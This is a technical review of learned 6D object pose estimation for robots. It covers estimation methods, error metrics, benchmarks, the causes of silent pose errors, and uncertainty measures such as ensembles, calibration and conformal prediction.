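# Consistency checks for learned robot perception: detecting silent errors in object pose estimation

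## Object poses, the methods that estimate them and how error is measured

Object pose estimation means computing an object's position and orientation from sensor data, usually a camera image or a depth measurement. Robots need the pose to pick parts out of a bin, push a connector into its socket or hand over a tool. The software that computes it, called a pose estimator, now usually contains a neural network. Such estimators are accurate on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong and still consist of six plausible numbers, just as a good one does. A consistency check tests whether an estimate agrees with something else, such as the image it came from, a second camera's image, a physical law or the resistance a gripper meets when it closes. The errors these checks can detect depend on how the estimator computes a pose and on what counts as an error.

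### Poses and coordinate frames

A pose consists of a rotation R, a 3×3 matrix that describes how the object is turned, and a translation t, three lengths that place the object's origin. The matrix has nine entries but only three degrees of freedom, so a pose amounts to six numbers, and the literature speaks of "6D" or "6DoF" pose. If p is a point on the object's 3D model, in the model's own coordinates, then the same point in camera coordinates is

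q = Rp + t.

Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *BOP-Refer*, a benchmark for locating objects in images, use this convention, and most of the field does too.

A robot cannot act on camera coordinates directly. Its controller works in a frame fixed to the robot's base, and the gripper has a frame of its own. Write T(A←B) for the rotation and translation that carry coordinates from frame B to frame A. The object's pose then reaches the gripper in two steps:

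T(base←object) = T(base←camera) · T(camera←object)

T(gripper←object) = T(base←gripper)⁻¹ · T(base←object)

The estimator supplies only the object's pose relative to the camera, T(camera←object). Calibration gives the camera's pose relative to the robot's base, and the joint angles give the gripper's pose relative to the same base. An error in any of these three poses changes the object's computed pose relative to the gripper. If the calibrated camera direction is off by half a degree, the computed position of an object one metre away is off by almost 9 mm, however accurate the estimator is.

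A rotation error moves points by an amount that grows with their distance from the object's origin. At 100 mm, a 2 degree error moves a point by 3.5 mm. Whether that matters depends on the task's tolerance, which is the largest pose error at which the task still succeeds safely. In *3D-Object Perception Transformer (3PT)*, Kalra, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) put the tolerance for pushing a memory module into its slot on a circuit board at 0.5 mm and 2 degrees. The tolerance for lifting a flat carton with a suction cup is far larger.

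### Aligning point clouds

The classical way to find a pose uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. Together, these measurements form a point cloud. Iterative closest point (ICP), an algorithm from 1992, fits points sampled from the object's 3D model to this cloud. Starting from an initial guess of the pose, ICP pairs each model point with the nearest measured point, then moves the model by the rotation and translation that minimize the distances between paired points. It repeats these steps until the model no longer moves.

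ICP is fast and needs no graphics processor, but it only refines its starting guess step by step. If that guess is poor, ICP settles into a local minimum, a pose that any small movement makes worse even though a much better pose exists elsewhere. In *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures*, Schneider, Shi and colleagues (2026) start ICP from the object's expected pose and report that it is likely to fail when the real pose differs substantially. Missing surface and structured sensor noise also cause errors. Many newer systems use a network to find the approximate pose and ICP as a last step to refine it.

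### Keypoints and Perspective-n-Point

One large family of learned estimators splits the work between a network and a piece of geometry. An engineer first picks keypoints, fixed and named points on the 3D model such as the corners of a box. The network then looks for each keypoint in the image, often by producing a heatmap whose peak marks the likeliest pixel. Geometry does the rest. For a camera with focal length f and image centre (c₁, c₂), a point at (X, Y, Z) in camera coordinates appears at the pixel

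(f·X/Z + c₁, f·Y/Z + c₂).

Perspective-n-Point (PnP) is the problem of finding the rotation R and translation t of an object from n keypoints whose positions are known on the model and have been located in the image. Solvers look for the pose with the smallest reprojection error, the distance in pixels between where the network located the keypoints and where the pose would put them. Three keypoints allow up to four poses, and a fourth keypoint normally determines which is correct. In practice the solver receives more than four keypoints and must allow for some being wrong. *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (Chan, 2026) uses a common safeguard called RANSAC, which solves the problem for small random subsets of the keypoints and keeps the pose that fits the most remaining keypoints.

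Chan points out that most of these networks locate each keypoint independently, even though the keypoints on a rigid object cannot move relative to one another. A network can therefore place them in an arrangement that no pose could produce, and an error in a single keypoint can directly cause an error in the estimated pose.

PnP also depends on the 3D model for the object's true size. In a single image, a small object close to the camera looks the same as a large one further away, so without the size the distance can only be guessed. Hodan and colleagues measured how large the resulting errors can be by asking 17 general vision-language models to draw 2D and 3D boxes around objects described in words. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 72.6% average precision for 2D boxes and 12.4% for 3D boxes. The models' 3D boxes usually sat on the right object when viewed in the image, but their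 depth was often wrong by more than the object's size.

### Render-and-compare

The other large family of methods proposes a pose, renders the 3D model as the camera would see it in that pose, compares the rendering with the real image, and corrects the pose. FoundationPose, a general estimator from NVIDIA that comes up often in later sections, does this with colour and depth images together. According to Schneider and colleagues, it first samples many candidate poses around the object's rough location. A refinement network then aligns the rendering of each candidate with the real image, and a scoring network scores all the refined candidates together. FoundationPose outputs the pose with the highest score.

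The method is appealing because it needs no training for a new object. The user supplies a 3D model, and networks trained on renderings of thousands of other objects do the comparison. This takes time because each candidate requires several renderings. *WAPR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this time by training a refiner to correct rotation errors of up to 90 degrees, whereas many earlier refiners needed a starting pose close to the correct one. In its fast setting, WAPR begins with only 12 candidates, refines them twice, keeps the best four and refines those three more times, all in under a second per image. It then uses FoundationPose's scoring network to choose the final pose.

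3PT, a system by Kalra and colleagues, combines the two families. It renders each candidate and matches pixels along the edges of the rendering to pixels in the real image. Every rendered pixel has a known position on the model, so the matches form a PnP problem, which 3PT can solve over several cameras at once and without depth data. It usually runs three rounds, discarding the lower-scoring half of the candidates after each.

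A scoring network of this kind learns to rank poses. 3PT trains its scorer to pick the pose with the smallest error from five perturbed poses of the same object. This works well for choosing among candidates, but the scorer still ranks one first when all of them are wrong.

### Measuring the error

To measure an error one needs the true pose, which researchers obtain by careful annotation of test images or from simulation. Call the true pose R and t, and the estimate R′ and t′. The translation error is the length of t′ − t. The rotation error is the single angle through which one would have to turn the object to get from the true orientation to the estimated one:

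θ = arccos( (tr(R′Rᵀ) − 1) / 2 ),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The angle runs from 0 to 180 degrees.

An angle and a length are awkward to combine, so a widely used alternative measures how far the object's surface has moved. ADD, the average distance of model points, takes m points x from the model and averages their displacement:

ADD = (1/m) Σₓ ‖(R′x + t′) − (Rx + t)‖.

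A common rule accepts a pose if ADD is below a tenth of the object's diameter. For symmetrical objects researchers use ADD-S, in which each point on the correctly placed model looks for the nearest point on the estimated one, whichever point that is:

ADD-S = (1/m) Σₓ min_y ‖(Rx + t) − (R′y + t′)‖.

(The largest of these nearest-point distances, in place of their mean, is the one-sided Hausdorff distance.)

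An estimator might place a plain can, 33 mm in radius and 100 mm high, in exactly the right position but turned 90 degrees about its own axis. The trace of R′Rᵀ is then 1, so θ = arccos(0) = 90 degrees. Points on the side wall are displaced by √2 × 33, or about 47 mm. Points on the lid and base are nearer the axis and move less, so ADD over the whole surface is about 43 mm. The can's diameter, measured corner to corner, is 120 mm, which makes the usual limit 12 mm, and ADD is more than three times that. ADD-S is almost zero because every point on the true can has a point of the turned can right beside it. The small remainder comes only from the gaps between sampled points, and is under a millimetre if they are 2 mm apart.

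The right metric depends on the task. The turn doesn't matter to a gripper that closes around the can, so ADD gives a false alarm. But if a robot has to place the can with its label facing the front of a shelf, the turn is a complete failure that ADD-S does not detect.

ADD-S can also be low for a wrong pose estimate when the object is only nearly symmetrical. For example, a mug might have a body 40 mm in radius and a handle that extends a further 30 mm and makes up a tenth of the surface. If the estimated pose is wrong by 180 degrees about the mug's vertical axis, the body still coincides with itself, so ADD-S cannot exceed 3 mm. But the estimate places the tip of the handle 140 mm from its true position, so a robot reaching for the handle would miss it.

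The field's main benchmark, BOP (Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation), avoids both problems by listing each object's symmetries in advance. It compares each estimate with every version of the true pose that a listed symmetry allows and uses the smallest error. One of its measures takes the largest displacement of any model point, so the estimate for the can passes and the one for the mug fails.

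### Data sets and current accuracy

Three data sets recur in research on checking poses, and BOP includes all of them:

- LINEMOD Occluded (LM-O) shows household objects in clutter, many of them partly hidden behind others.
- YCB-Video (YCB-V) consists of videos of 21 everyday products such as food cans, boxes and tools.
- T-LESS contains 30 industrial parts without distinctive colour or texture, many of them symmetrical or similar to one another.

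BOP reports two kinds of score, average recall (AR) and average precision (AP). AR is the share of objects for which a method finds an acceptable pose, averaged over strict and lenient limits and over several error measures. BOP uses it when the method is given a list of the objects in the image. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025) introduced a harder detection task without this list, which BOP scores by AP. Kalra and colleagues prefer AP because, unlike AR, it also penalises poses for objects that are not there.

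According to BOP (2025), the best AR for objects seen in training rose from 56.9% to 86.0% on the seven core data sets. For objects known only from a 3D model, a March 2026 version of WAPR leads BOP's leaderboard at 84.5%, while FoundationPose scores 73.4%. It takes about 51 seconds per image, but a faster variant reaches 80.6% in 0.7 seconds. On BOP's industrial data sets, which contain crowded scenes like those a robot faces when it picks parts from a bin, 3PT leads with 88.1% AP from several colour or greyscale views, and FoundationPose scores 49.5% from one view with depth. The 2025 round was the last to centre on pose. R6D (2026), the workshop that hosts the challenge, has turned to finding objects from a description in words.

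These figures are averages over limits, objects and scenes, and the underlying results vary widely, so they don't give the chance that the next pose is wrong. From a single colour image, 3PT averages 66.0% AP on the core data sets, but Kalra and colleagues report 79.6% on one of them and 37.1% on another, IC-BIN, which shows full bins. *SenseShift6D* (2025), a study of how camera settings affect pose estimates, shows a similar spread between objects. With default settings, the estimator GigaPose had an overall recall of 85.3% on the largest-displacement measure, with 96.5% for a tin case and 68.0% for a Pringles can. With the most favourable control of the camera settings, recall for the Pringles can rose to 95.3%.

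Success on the task itself is better evidence, but ruling out rare failures takes many trials. 3PT guided 96 insertions of the memory module, and all succeeded. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of 3%, or nearly two failures an hour for a robot making one insertion a minute.

### Scoring a failure detector

A detector of bad poses needs its own metrics. Chan defines a failure as a rotation error above a chosen limit and treats it as the "positive" case, the one the detector should find. Each pose then falls into one of four groups: a bad pose that the detector flags, a bad pose it accepts (a missed error), a good pose it flags (a false alarm), and a good pose it accepts.

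For an error detector, recall is the share of bad poses that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms raised for bad poses. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. BOP's scores also use the term recall, but there it counts good poses found.

Suppose an estimator produces 1,000 poses, of which 50 are bad, and the detector raises 80 alarms, 40 of them for bad poses. Recall is 40/50, or 80%. Precision is 40/80, or 50%, and F1 is 0.62. The detector classifies 950 of the 1,000 poses correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A detector that never raises an alarm would have the same accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare.

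Most detectors output a number and raise an alarm when it crosses a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad pose gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers all thresholds but depends on how common failures are.

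That dependence matters on a factory floor. If the detector from the example stays the same, with the same AUROC, but the estimator improves until only 5 poses in 1,000 are bad, the detector still catches four of the five. It also raises about 42 false alarms, so precision drops from 50% to 9%.

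## What makes a pose error silent, and what causes such errors

A pose error is silent if it exceeds the task's tolerance and the system does not flag it before the robot acts on the pose. The tolerance depends on what the robot is about to do, so knowing the true pose is not enough to tell whether an error is silent. Whether the error is flagged depends on the whole system. An estimator may give a bad pose a low confidence score, but the error is still silent if the controller ignores the score. A collision that stops the arm does not count as a warning, because the robot has already acted on the pose.

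Three other outcomes are easy to confuse with silent errors. In a missed detection, the system finds no object, so the part stays in the bin. This delays the work but doesn't send the gripper to the wrong place. In a flagged failure, the system outputs a bad pose but also raises an alarm, so the robot can take another image or call an operator. A harmless error is one that stays within the tolerance.

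An estimator that reports its uncertainty can keep a pose error from being silent. The network in *Explaining the Ambiguity of Object Detection and 6D Pose From Visual Data* (2018) outputs several pose hypotheses for each object, 30 in one of its illustrations. For a symmetrical part, the hypotheses spread out around the axis of symmetry, which indicates to the controller which rotation is in doubt. If later software keeps only one hypothesis, that information is lost and the error can become silent.

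### Tolerance depends on the task

Suppose a pose estimate is off by 5 mm sideways. A suction cup that lands 5 mm from the middle of a carton's lid still lifts the carton, so the error is harmless. But a peg meant for a hole with half a millimetre of clearance will strike the surface around the hole and may damage the part or the tool, and in that case the error is silent if the system gives no warning.

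Measured failure rates depend just as strongly on the limit. In *6D Pose Estimation with Combined Deep Learning and 3D Vision Techniques*, Le, Le and colleagues (2021) tested a system that finds objects with a neural network and then matches their shapes to depth data. They collected 2,700 pose estimates for nine household objects on a turntable. With limits of 5 cm and 5 degrees, 97.4% of the estimates passed, compared with 84.5% at 3 cm and 3 degrees. For the smallest object, a glue bottle, the pass rate fell from 86.0% to 50.3%.

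In *Reliability-aware Execution Gating for Near-field and Off-axis Vision-guided Robotic Alignment*, Hu, Cao and Li (2026) argue that small pose errors can grow as they pass through the robot's chain of coordinate frames, which can push the robot outside the task's tolerance. In their trials, an arm with a camera aligned itself with a target in a single move, and a trial counted as a success only if the final position and orientation were both within set limits. With EPnP, a classical solver for the PnP problem, success fell from 90.0% at a camera distance of 200 mm to 21.7% at 1,000 mm. Distance also makes the pose estimates worse, so these trials don't isolate the effect of the geometry.

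Many grasps, however, succeed even when the estimated pose is visibly off, as Thalhammer, Bauer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges for Monocular 6D Object Pose Estimation in Robotics*, a survey later extended to papers from 2024. For example, two fingers closing on a box can push it into line. How much error a grasp tolerates depends on factors that pose benchmarks leave out. *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (2025) evaluates estimators by simulating grasps, which requires each object's weight and friction, and BOP's data sets include neither.

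### Two harder cases

The can from the previous section shows that a tolerance needs more than one number. A gripper closing around the can tolerates any error in rotation about its axis, but perhaps only a few degrees of tilt. If the label must face forwards to within 10 degrees, only 20 of the 360 degrees of rotation are acceptable, and an estimator that uses only shape can meet this tolerance only by luck. *ZePHyR* (2021), which rates candidate poses by both shape and colour, found the right orientation of two labelled cans where a shape-only method failed. Considering only rotation about the axis, if the shape-only method's choice were effectively random, about 94% of its poses would be silent errors in the labelling task, but none would be errors in the grasping task.

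The other case is a correct pose of the wrong object. Thalhammer and colleagues note that object 6 in the T-LESS data set has the same shape as one part of object 7. An estimator looking for object 6 could place its 3D model exactly on that part of object 7. Translation and rotation error are then undefined, because there is no object 6 there and so no true pose to compare with, but the robot would still pick up the wrong part. The definition covers this case if the output is treated as an object name and a pose, and both must be correct.

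### Why the estimator still returns a pose

Most estimators end with a step that produces a pose for almost any input. A network that regresses the pose directly outputs a fixed set of numbers, which the software converts into a valid rotation and a translation. PnP solvers and render-and-compare methods return their best-fitting pose, however poor the fit. Unless a developer adds a rejection test, an estimator can return a plausible pose for a photograph of an empty table.

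Training does not usually correct this. In standard supervised training, each example shows the object and includes its true pose, and training reduces a loss that grows with the difference between the network's output and that pose. No example is labeled "cannot tell", so training does not reward the network for giving no pose.

Benchmarks long gave developers little reason to let an estimator withhold a pose. Until 2024, BOP scored poses only by recall, which treats a wrong pose the same as a missing one, so a guess could raise the score but not lower it. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* also requires a pose for every object with at least 10% of its projected surface visible. The newer precision score penalises wrong poses, but only slightly if they have lower confidence scores than the correct ones.

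Ambiguous images also cause errors. According to *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects* (2021), methods that regress the pose directly usually assume that the possible poses cluster around a single pose. If a square block is equally likely to be at 0 or 90 degrees, a network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting 45 degrees, which is certainly wrong. With other training losses, the network predicts one of the two poses and is wrong half the time.

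### The sim-to-real gap

Labelling real images with exact poses is slow, so developers train many estimators mainly on renderings. Real images differ from renderings in lighting, sensor noise and surface wear. The network still computes internal features from an unfamiliar image, and its last layers convert them into a pose just as they would for a rendering.

Thalhammer and colleagues compare the same estimators trained with and without real images. Adding real images to the renderings raised the average recall of the estimator GDRNet++ from 71.3% to 82.5% on YCB-V and from 75.2% to 83.1% on TUD-L, a data set with strong changes in lighting. On T-LESS, recall fell slightly, from 79.6% to 78.6%. The gap between rendered and real images doesn't account for all of the improvement on YCB-V. Part of it came from better object detection, and more data of any kind might have helped, since YCB-V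 has more than 18 times as many real training images per object as T-LESS. Thalhammer and colleagues consider the gap largely closed on standard data sets, but they are less confident about settings such as underwater work and satellite repair, where optics and lighting are very different.

### Occlusion

Evidence about an object's pose is lost when another object hides part of it or when it hides part of itself. When a cup's handle is behind its body, every rotation that keeps the handle out of sight fits the image equally well. Such an image is a degenerate input, which is sensor data that several clearly different poses fit equally well. The estimator matches the visible part of the object, and the pose it chooses determines where the 3D model places the rest.

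Le and colleagues staged two examples, one with most of an iron covered by other objects and one with a lamp turned so that its head hid its body and base. In both cases the estimates switched between right and wrong. *AlignPose*, which presents a method for refining poses over several camera views, reports a failure in which a wooden block hid part of a bleach bottle from every camera. The estimated pose differed from the true one in the hidden region, where it could not be checked against any image.

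Researchers still don't understand well how much of an object, or which part, must be visible for an accurate pose estimate. Thalhammer and colleagues found no detailed, systematic study of how particular patterns of occlusion affect accuracy.

### Near-symmetry and flips

The glue bottle that Le and colleagues tested looks the same from front and back except for the embossed letters "KS" on one side. When other objects partly covered the bottle, the estimate alternated between the correct pose and a flipped one.

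The pose stage in this system uses a classical method that describes pairs of points in the depth data by the distance between the points and three angles that depend on which way the surface faces at each point. It then finds similar pairs on the 3D model, and each match votes for a pose. Turning the bottle around changes hardly any of these distances and angles, so the correct pose and the flipped one get almost the same number of votes, and small changes in the measurements can determine which gets more. A neural network given the same depth data would have little more information to tell the two poses apart.

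A flipped pose looks normal in a single output because the position is right and the object model covers nearly the same measured points. Le and colleagues add that some applications can accept either side as correct. The flip is harmless in those applications, but it is a silent error if the robot has to apply a sticker to the side opposite the letters.

Colour images are not always enough to determine an object's orientation. *AlignPose* estimated the wrong orientation for a cup with the same text on both sides. *Indirect Object-to-Robot Pose Estimation from an External Monocular RGB Camera* (2020) uses the term "pseudo-symmetry" for objects such as a cookie box whose front and back differ only by a small lip. *Symmetry and Uncertainty-Aware Object SLAM for 6DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2022) lists upside-down pose estimates, including one for a bowl, as a common failure of a system that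 tracks objects over many frames. Such an error is serious if a robot is about to pour something into the bowl.

### Shiny and transparent surfaces

Many depth cameras rely on light that an object reflects back. Polished metal can reflect this light away from the camera, and glass lets much of it through, so the camera may record a gap or the distance to something behind the object. Schneider and colleagues produced such errors by opening food cans, whose hollow metal interiors distort the measurements. ICP tolerates small random errors because it averages over many points. When a whole patch of surface appears in the wrong place, the average shifts, and ICP moves the model towards the false surface. FoundationPose also performed poorly when the researchers wrapped objects in foil.

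Pose estimators that don't use depth cameras can still do poorly on metal objects. *AlignPose* reports that FoundPose, which uses a single colour image, had an average recall of 80.3% on a full data set of household objects, 75.1% on the glass objects and 19.3% on the metal ones. Highlights on metal shift when the lamp or camera moves, so the same spoon in the same pose can look quite different.

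Many of the errors on metal objects were in depth. Recall was 31.5% when error was measured by how far the model moved in the image, but 15.3% when it was measured by how far the model's surface moved in space. On the full data set, the two figures were close, at 82.7% and 79.0%. In one example, the estimated pose of thin cutlery looks correct from the first camera, but a second camera reveals a large error in position.

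*IndustryShapes* (2026), a benchmark of assembly parts and tools, also found much lower scores for a thin, reflective part than for another of its objects. This comparison cannot separate the effect of thinness from that of reflectivity.

### The wrong object or the wrong model

Many systems first detect an object in the image, then give the pose estimator the cropped image and the object's name. If the name is wrong, the estimator fits the wrong 3D model to the crop as well as it can. *BOP Challenge 2024* identifies detection as the main bottleneck for objects not seen in training. The best detector for these objects reached 52.0% average precision, compared with 79.8% for a detector trained on its target objects. In *AlignPose*, replacing the best of three detectors with the worst cut the method's pose precision from 79.8% to 37.0% on one industrial data set. Both missed objects and wrong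 poses lower the pose scores, so the share of errors that were silent is unknown.

The 3D model can be wrong even when the object is correctly identified, for instance after a manufacturer changes a package. If the real box is 5% smaller than its model, an estimator using a single colour image places it about 5% too far away. At one metre the error is about 50 mm, yet the model's outline still fits the image almost perfectly.

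### Motion between sensing and acting

A pose estimate that is correct when the camera takes the image can be wrong by the time the gripper arrives. In a grasping test by Le and colleagues, a robot picking rubber ducks and toy bananas from piles succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts. The researchers attribute most of the failures to the gripper, whose fingers were too large for the gaps, hit neighbouring objects and shifted the target before they closed.

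Computing time adds to the delay. Schneider and colleagues measured an average of 1.36 seconds per estimate for FoundationPose. An object rolling at 10 mm per second travels almost 14 mm in that time, before the arm begins to move. The estimated pose is plausible because it was correct for the image the estimator received, so better training would not prevent the error. A calibration error similarly produces a pose that is right relative to the camera but wrong relative to the robot.

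### How often each cause occurs

No published study appears to have measured how often each of these causes produces silent errors in working robots. The closest is a survey by Thalhammer and colleagues, which counts how many papers address each problem. Of 72 papers from 2021 to 2024, 11 aimed to address the gap between training and test data, 10 occlusion, 6 symmetry and 5 difficult materials. Only 3 were about estimating uncertainty. These counts don't show how common each cause is, because a cause may be studied often simply because a good data set for it exists.

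Schneider and colleagues measure failures, but in scenes they arranged to contain a particular problem, with 20 grasps for each. FoundationPose led to a successful grasp in 70% of the scenes with occlusion and 30% of those with distorted depth data. How often each problem causes failures in practice also depends on how often it occurs. If occlusion affected 20% of a robot's picks and depth distortion 1%, occlusion would cause failures in 6% of all picks and depth distortion in 0.7%. With the shares reversed, occlusion would cause failures in 0.3% and depth distortion in 14%.

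A factory can't get these frequencies from its alarm log either, since silent errors never raise an alarm. It would need to check a random sample of poses, including those that seemed fine, against an independent and more accurate measurement.

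## What an estimator's own confidence can and cannot tell

An estimator that flagged its own bad poses would expose silent errors with almost no overhead. Many estimators already attach a number to each pose, which developers usually call a confidence. But "confidence" can mean a score, a probability or a guarantee, and these support very different conclusions.

A confidence score should be higher for better poses, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such poses are good. If a probability is calibrated, about 90% of the poses given a probability of 90% are within the stated error limit. A method with guaranteed coverage outputs a set of possible poses instead of a single number. If it guarantees 90% coverage, its sets contain the true pose at least 90% of the time, as long as its assumptions hold.

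A score can be useful without being calibrated. If every good pose gets 0.6 and every bad one 0.5, a threshold of 0.55 separates them perfectly, although neither score matches the probability that the pose is good. Scores can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying bad poses, as when 95% of an estimator's poses are good and it gives every pose a 95% probability of being good.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

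DOPE, a keypoint estimator from 2018, computes its confidence score in a typical way. Its network produces a heatmap for each corner of a box around the object and one for the box's centre. The score is the height of the peak in the centre's heatmap, so it can stay high when the network has misplaced a corner.

Confidence scores can be wrong on unfamiliar images. The network is trained to produce high peaks at the right pixels and low values elsewhere, but only on the training images. If a reflection in a real photograph produces the same internal features as the corner of a carton, it also produces the same high peak. Because the pose and the score are computed from the same features, an error in those features can produce a wrong pose with a high score.

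Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Object Pose Estimation*, measured how well DOPE's score predicts its errors. They trained DOPE only on renderings and tested it on real photographs of 28 toy grocery items. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting the poses by uncertainty also sorts them by error, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.26 for DOPE's score and 0.40 for the score of a larger version of the network.

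Researchers distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensembles for 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2024) describes the first as inherent in the input, as with image noise, and the second as coming from the network's lack of knowledge. Unfamiliar input mainly raises epistemic uncertainty, which a single network cannot measure directly.

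### Learned pose distributions

Some networks output a distribution over poses. The distribution over position is often a Gaussian, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. Rotations wrap around, so many networks represent them with a Bingham distribution, the counterpart of the Gaussian for orientations. Other networks don't restrict the distribution to a particular shape, so they can represent several separate possibilities, such as the correct and flipped poses of the glue bottle.

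Adding variances to an existing estimator takes little work. *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025) describes freezing a trained pose network, attaching extra output layers and training only these for 10 epochs. The researchers then counted how often the true value fell inside the predicted interval along a simulated trajectory. Using the predicted variances instead of fixed values improved a system that locates a robot relative to objects.

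As the title indicates, these layers learn the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. They can learn that small or blurred objects lead to larger errors, because the training images include such cases. For kinds of images not seen in training, the predicted variance is as much an extrapolation as the pose. Wursthorn and colleagues similarly describe single-network methods in general as sensitive to the network's architecture and training data. They add that researchers often don't check the quality of the uncertainties.

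### Disagreement between estimators

Disagreement among several estimators can reveal uncertainty that a single estimator cannot. Training makes their outputs similar on familiar images, where all of them should be close to the true pose, but it doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar images.

Shi and colleagues turn this into a number. They run K different estimators on the same image, where K is two or three, and average the ADD between every pair of poses:

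d = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ ADD(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

With two estimators, d is the ADD between their poses. With three, suppose two poses differ by 4 mm and the third differs from them by 30 mm and 32 mm. Then d is 22 mm, which is a clear warning, but the two similar poses may both be excellent because d describes the whole group rather than the particular pose the robot will use.

The method needs no retraining or labelled images. Shi and colleagues used the original DOPE, the larger version, and a copy of DOPE trained on images from a different renderer. On the real photographs, disagreement between the first two had a correlation of 0.55 with the original's errors, compared with 0.26 for the original's confidence score. A small network that learned its own measure of disagreement from labelled photographs did only slightly better, at 0.58. For the copy trained on the other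 renderer, the best pair reached 0.68 and all three estimators together reached 0.62. Adding the third estimator therefore did not help, although the difference is small compared with the variation between objects.

They also compared their method with GUAPO, which uses only one network. GUAPO moves each keypoint at random within the blur around its heatmap peak, recomputes the pose many times and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Its correlation for the original DOPE was 0.45. When a peak is sharp but in the wrong place, GUAPO barely moves the keypoint, so the spread stays small despite the error.

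The best-known result comes from a grasping test in which a robot arm photographed a cluttered workspace from six viewpoints and the software chose the view with the lowest uncertainty. The arm then used the original DOPE's pose from that view to grasp the target. Each of the three methods had 20 trials, five for each of four objects, in the same scenes.

| How the view was chosen | Stable grasp | Object slipped | Missed the object |
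|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE's confidence score | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| GUAPO | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| ADD disagreement | 90% | 10% | 0% |

(The paper's introduction gives the 35% to GUAPO and the 25% to the confidence score, but the abstract doesn't say which is which.)

An increase from 7 to 18 successes in 20 is too large to be luck, but with so few trials the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are about 15% to 59% with the confidence score and 68% to 99% with disagreement. The result is also early, and the estimators were much less accurate than current ones. The robot always grasped and used disagreement only to choose among six poses, so the test did not evaluate disagreement as an alarm.

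Choosing the best available view is easier than deciding whether that view is good enough. In a simulated version with 45 views per scene, the view with the lowest disagreement still had an average error of 3.5 cm, compared with 1.0 cm for the view with the smallest true error. Low disagreement can also be misleading because estimators trained on similar data may share an error. High disagreement can be a false alarm when the object is symmetrical, because two correct poses can be far apart by ADD.

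### Are the reported uncertainties calibrated?

Wursthorn and colleagues used a more standard ensemble, training ten copies of one estimator, SurfEmb, from different random starting weights. To handle symmetry, they replaced each pose with an equivalent orientation, chosen so that the ten were as similar as possible, before comparing them. The mean and standard deviation of the ten poses define a Gaussian for each part of the pose.

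Such a Gaussian makes claims that one can count. For example, it gives a value below which the true coordinate should lie 10% of the time. If this happens for 11% of the test objects, calibration at that level is almost perfect. Wursthorn and colleagues repeat this at levels from 0 to 100% and compute

calibration score = 1 − A / 0.25,

where A is the average gap between the claimed and observed frequencies. A score of 96% therefore means an average gap of one percentage point, and a score of 34% means a gap of about 17 points.

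For the raw output of the networks, which matches pixels to points on the object's surface, the score on T-LESS was 96.0%. The poses that SurfEmb computed from this output scored lower:

| Part of the pose | T-LESS | YCB-V |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, before refinement | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| Orientation, after refinement | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| Position, without depth data | 65.2% | 33.6% |
| Position, with depth data | 57.6% | 44.3% |

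Wursthorn and colleagues conclude that the later steps, PnP and refinement, spoil the calibration of the network's output. They do not explain why depth data improved the position score on one data set and lowered it on the other. The score also depends on how the rotation is represented. On T-LESS, it was 90.5% with an axis and an angle and 76.7% with quaternions.

These figures are for favourable conditions. The researchers gave the networks correctly cropped images, so the figures exclude errors by the object detector, and they left out objects with less than 10% of their surface visible.

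More recent tests confirm that Gaussian uncertainty can be unreliable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025) computed it for poses from PnP. Regions meant to contain the true pose 90% of the time contained it 93.0% of the time on LM-O, but only 21.2% of the time in drone footage of a remote-controlled car. Regions meant to contain it 10% of the time contained it 59.0% of the time on LM-O.

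### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction measures how large a method's errors were on a set of labelled images and uses them to decide how wide a margin to put around the next estimate. It does not assume that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) applies it to a network that uses heatmaps to find keypoints.

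They first run the trained network on n calibration images for which the true pose is known. For each keypoint k, let qₖ be the pixel at the heatmap's peak, pₖ the height of the peak and yₖ the true location. The image's calibration score is

s = maxₖ pₖ · ‖yₖ − qₖ‖.

The score is high if the network is confident and far off, and the maximum means that the worst keypoint determines it.

The next step is to choose an error rate ε, such as 10%, and sort the n calibration scores. The threshold α is the ⌊(n + 1)ε⌋-th largest score, where the brackets mean rounding down. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), which applies the same technique to robot mapping, gets the same threshold by counting up from the smallest score to position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

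Suppose there are 19 calibration images and the four highest scores are 3.4, 3.9, 4.6 and 11.2. With ε = 10%, the position is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so α is the second-highest score, 4.6. A new image brings the total to 20 scores, although nobody can compute its score without the true pose. If the new image resembles the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It exceeds 4.6 only if it ranks first or second, which has probability 2/20, so it is at most 4.6 with probability 90%.

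The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is. If the highest score were 1,120 instead of 11.2, α would stay the same. But the argument does require enough images. With only eight, the position rounds down to zero, so there is no finite threshold at the 90% level. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 images.

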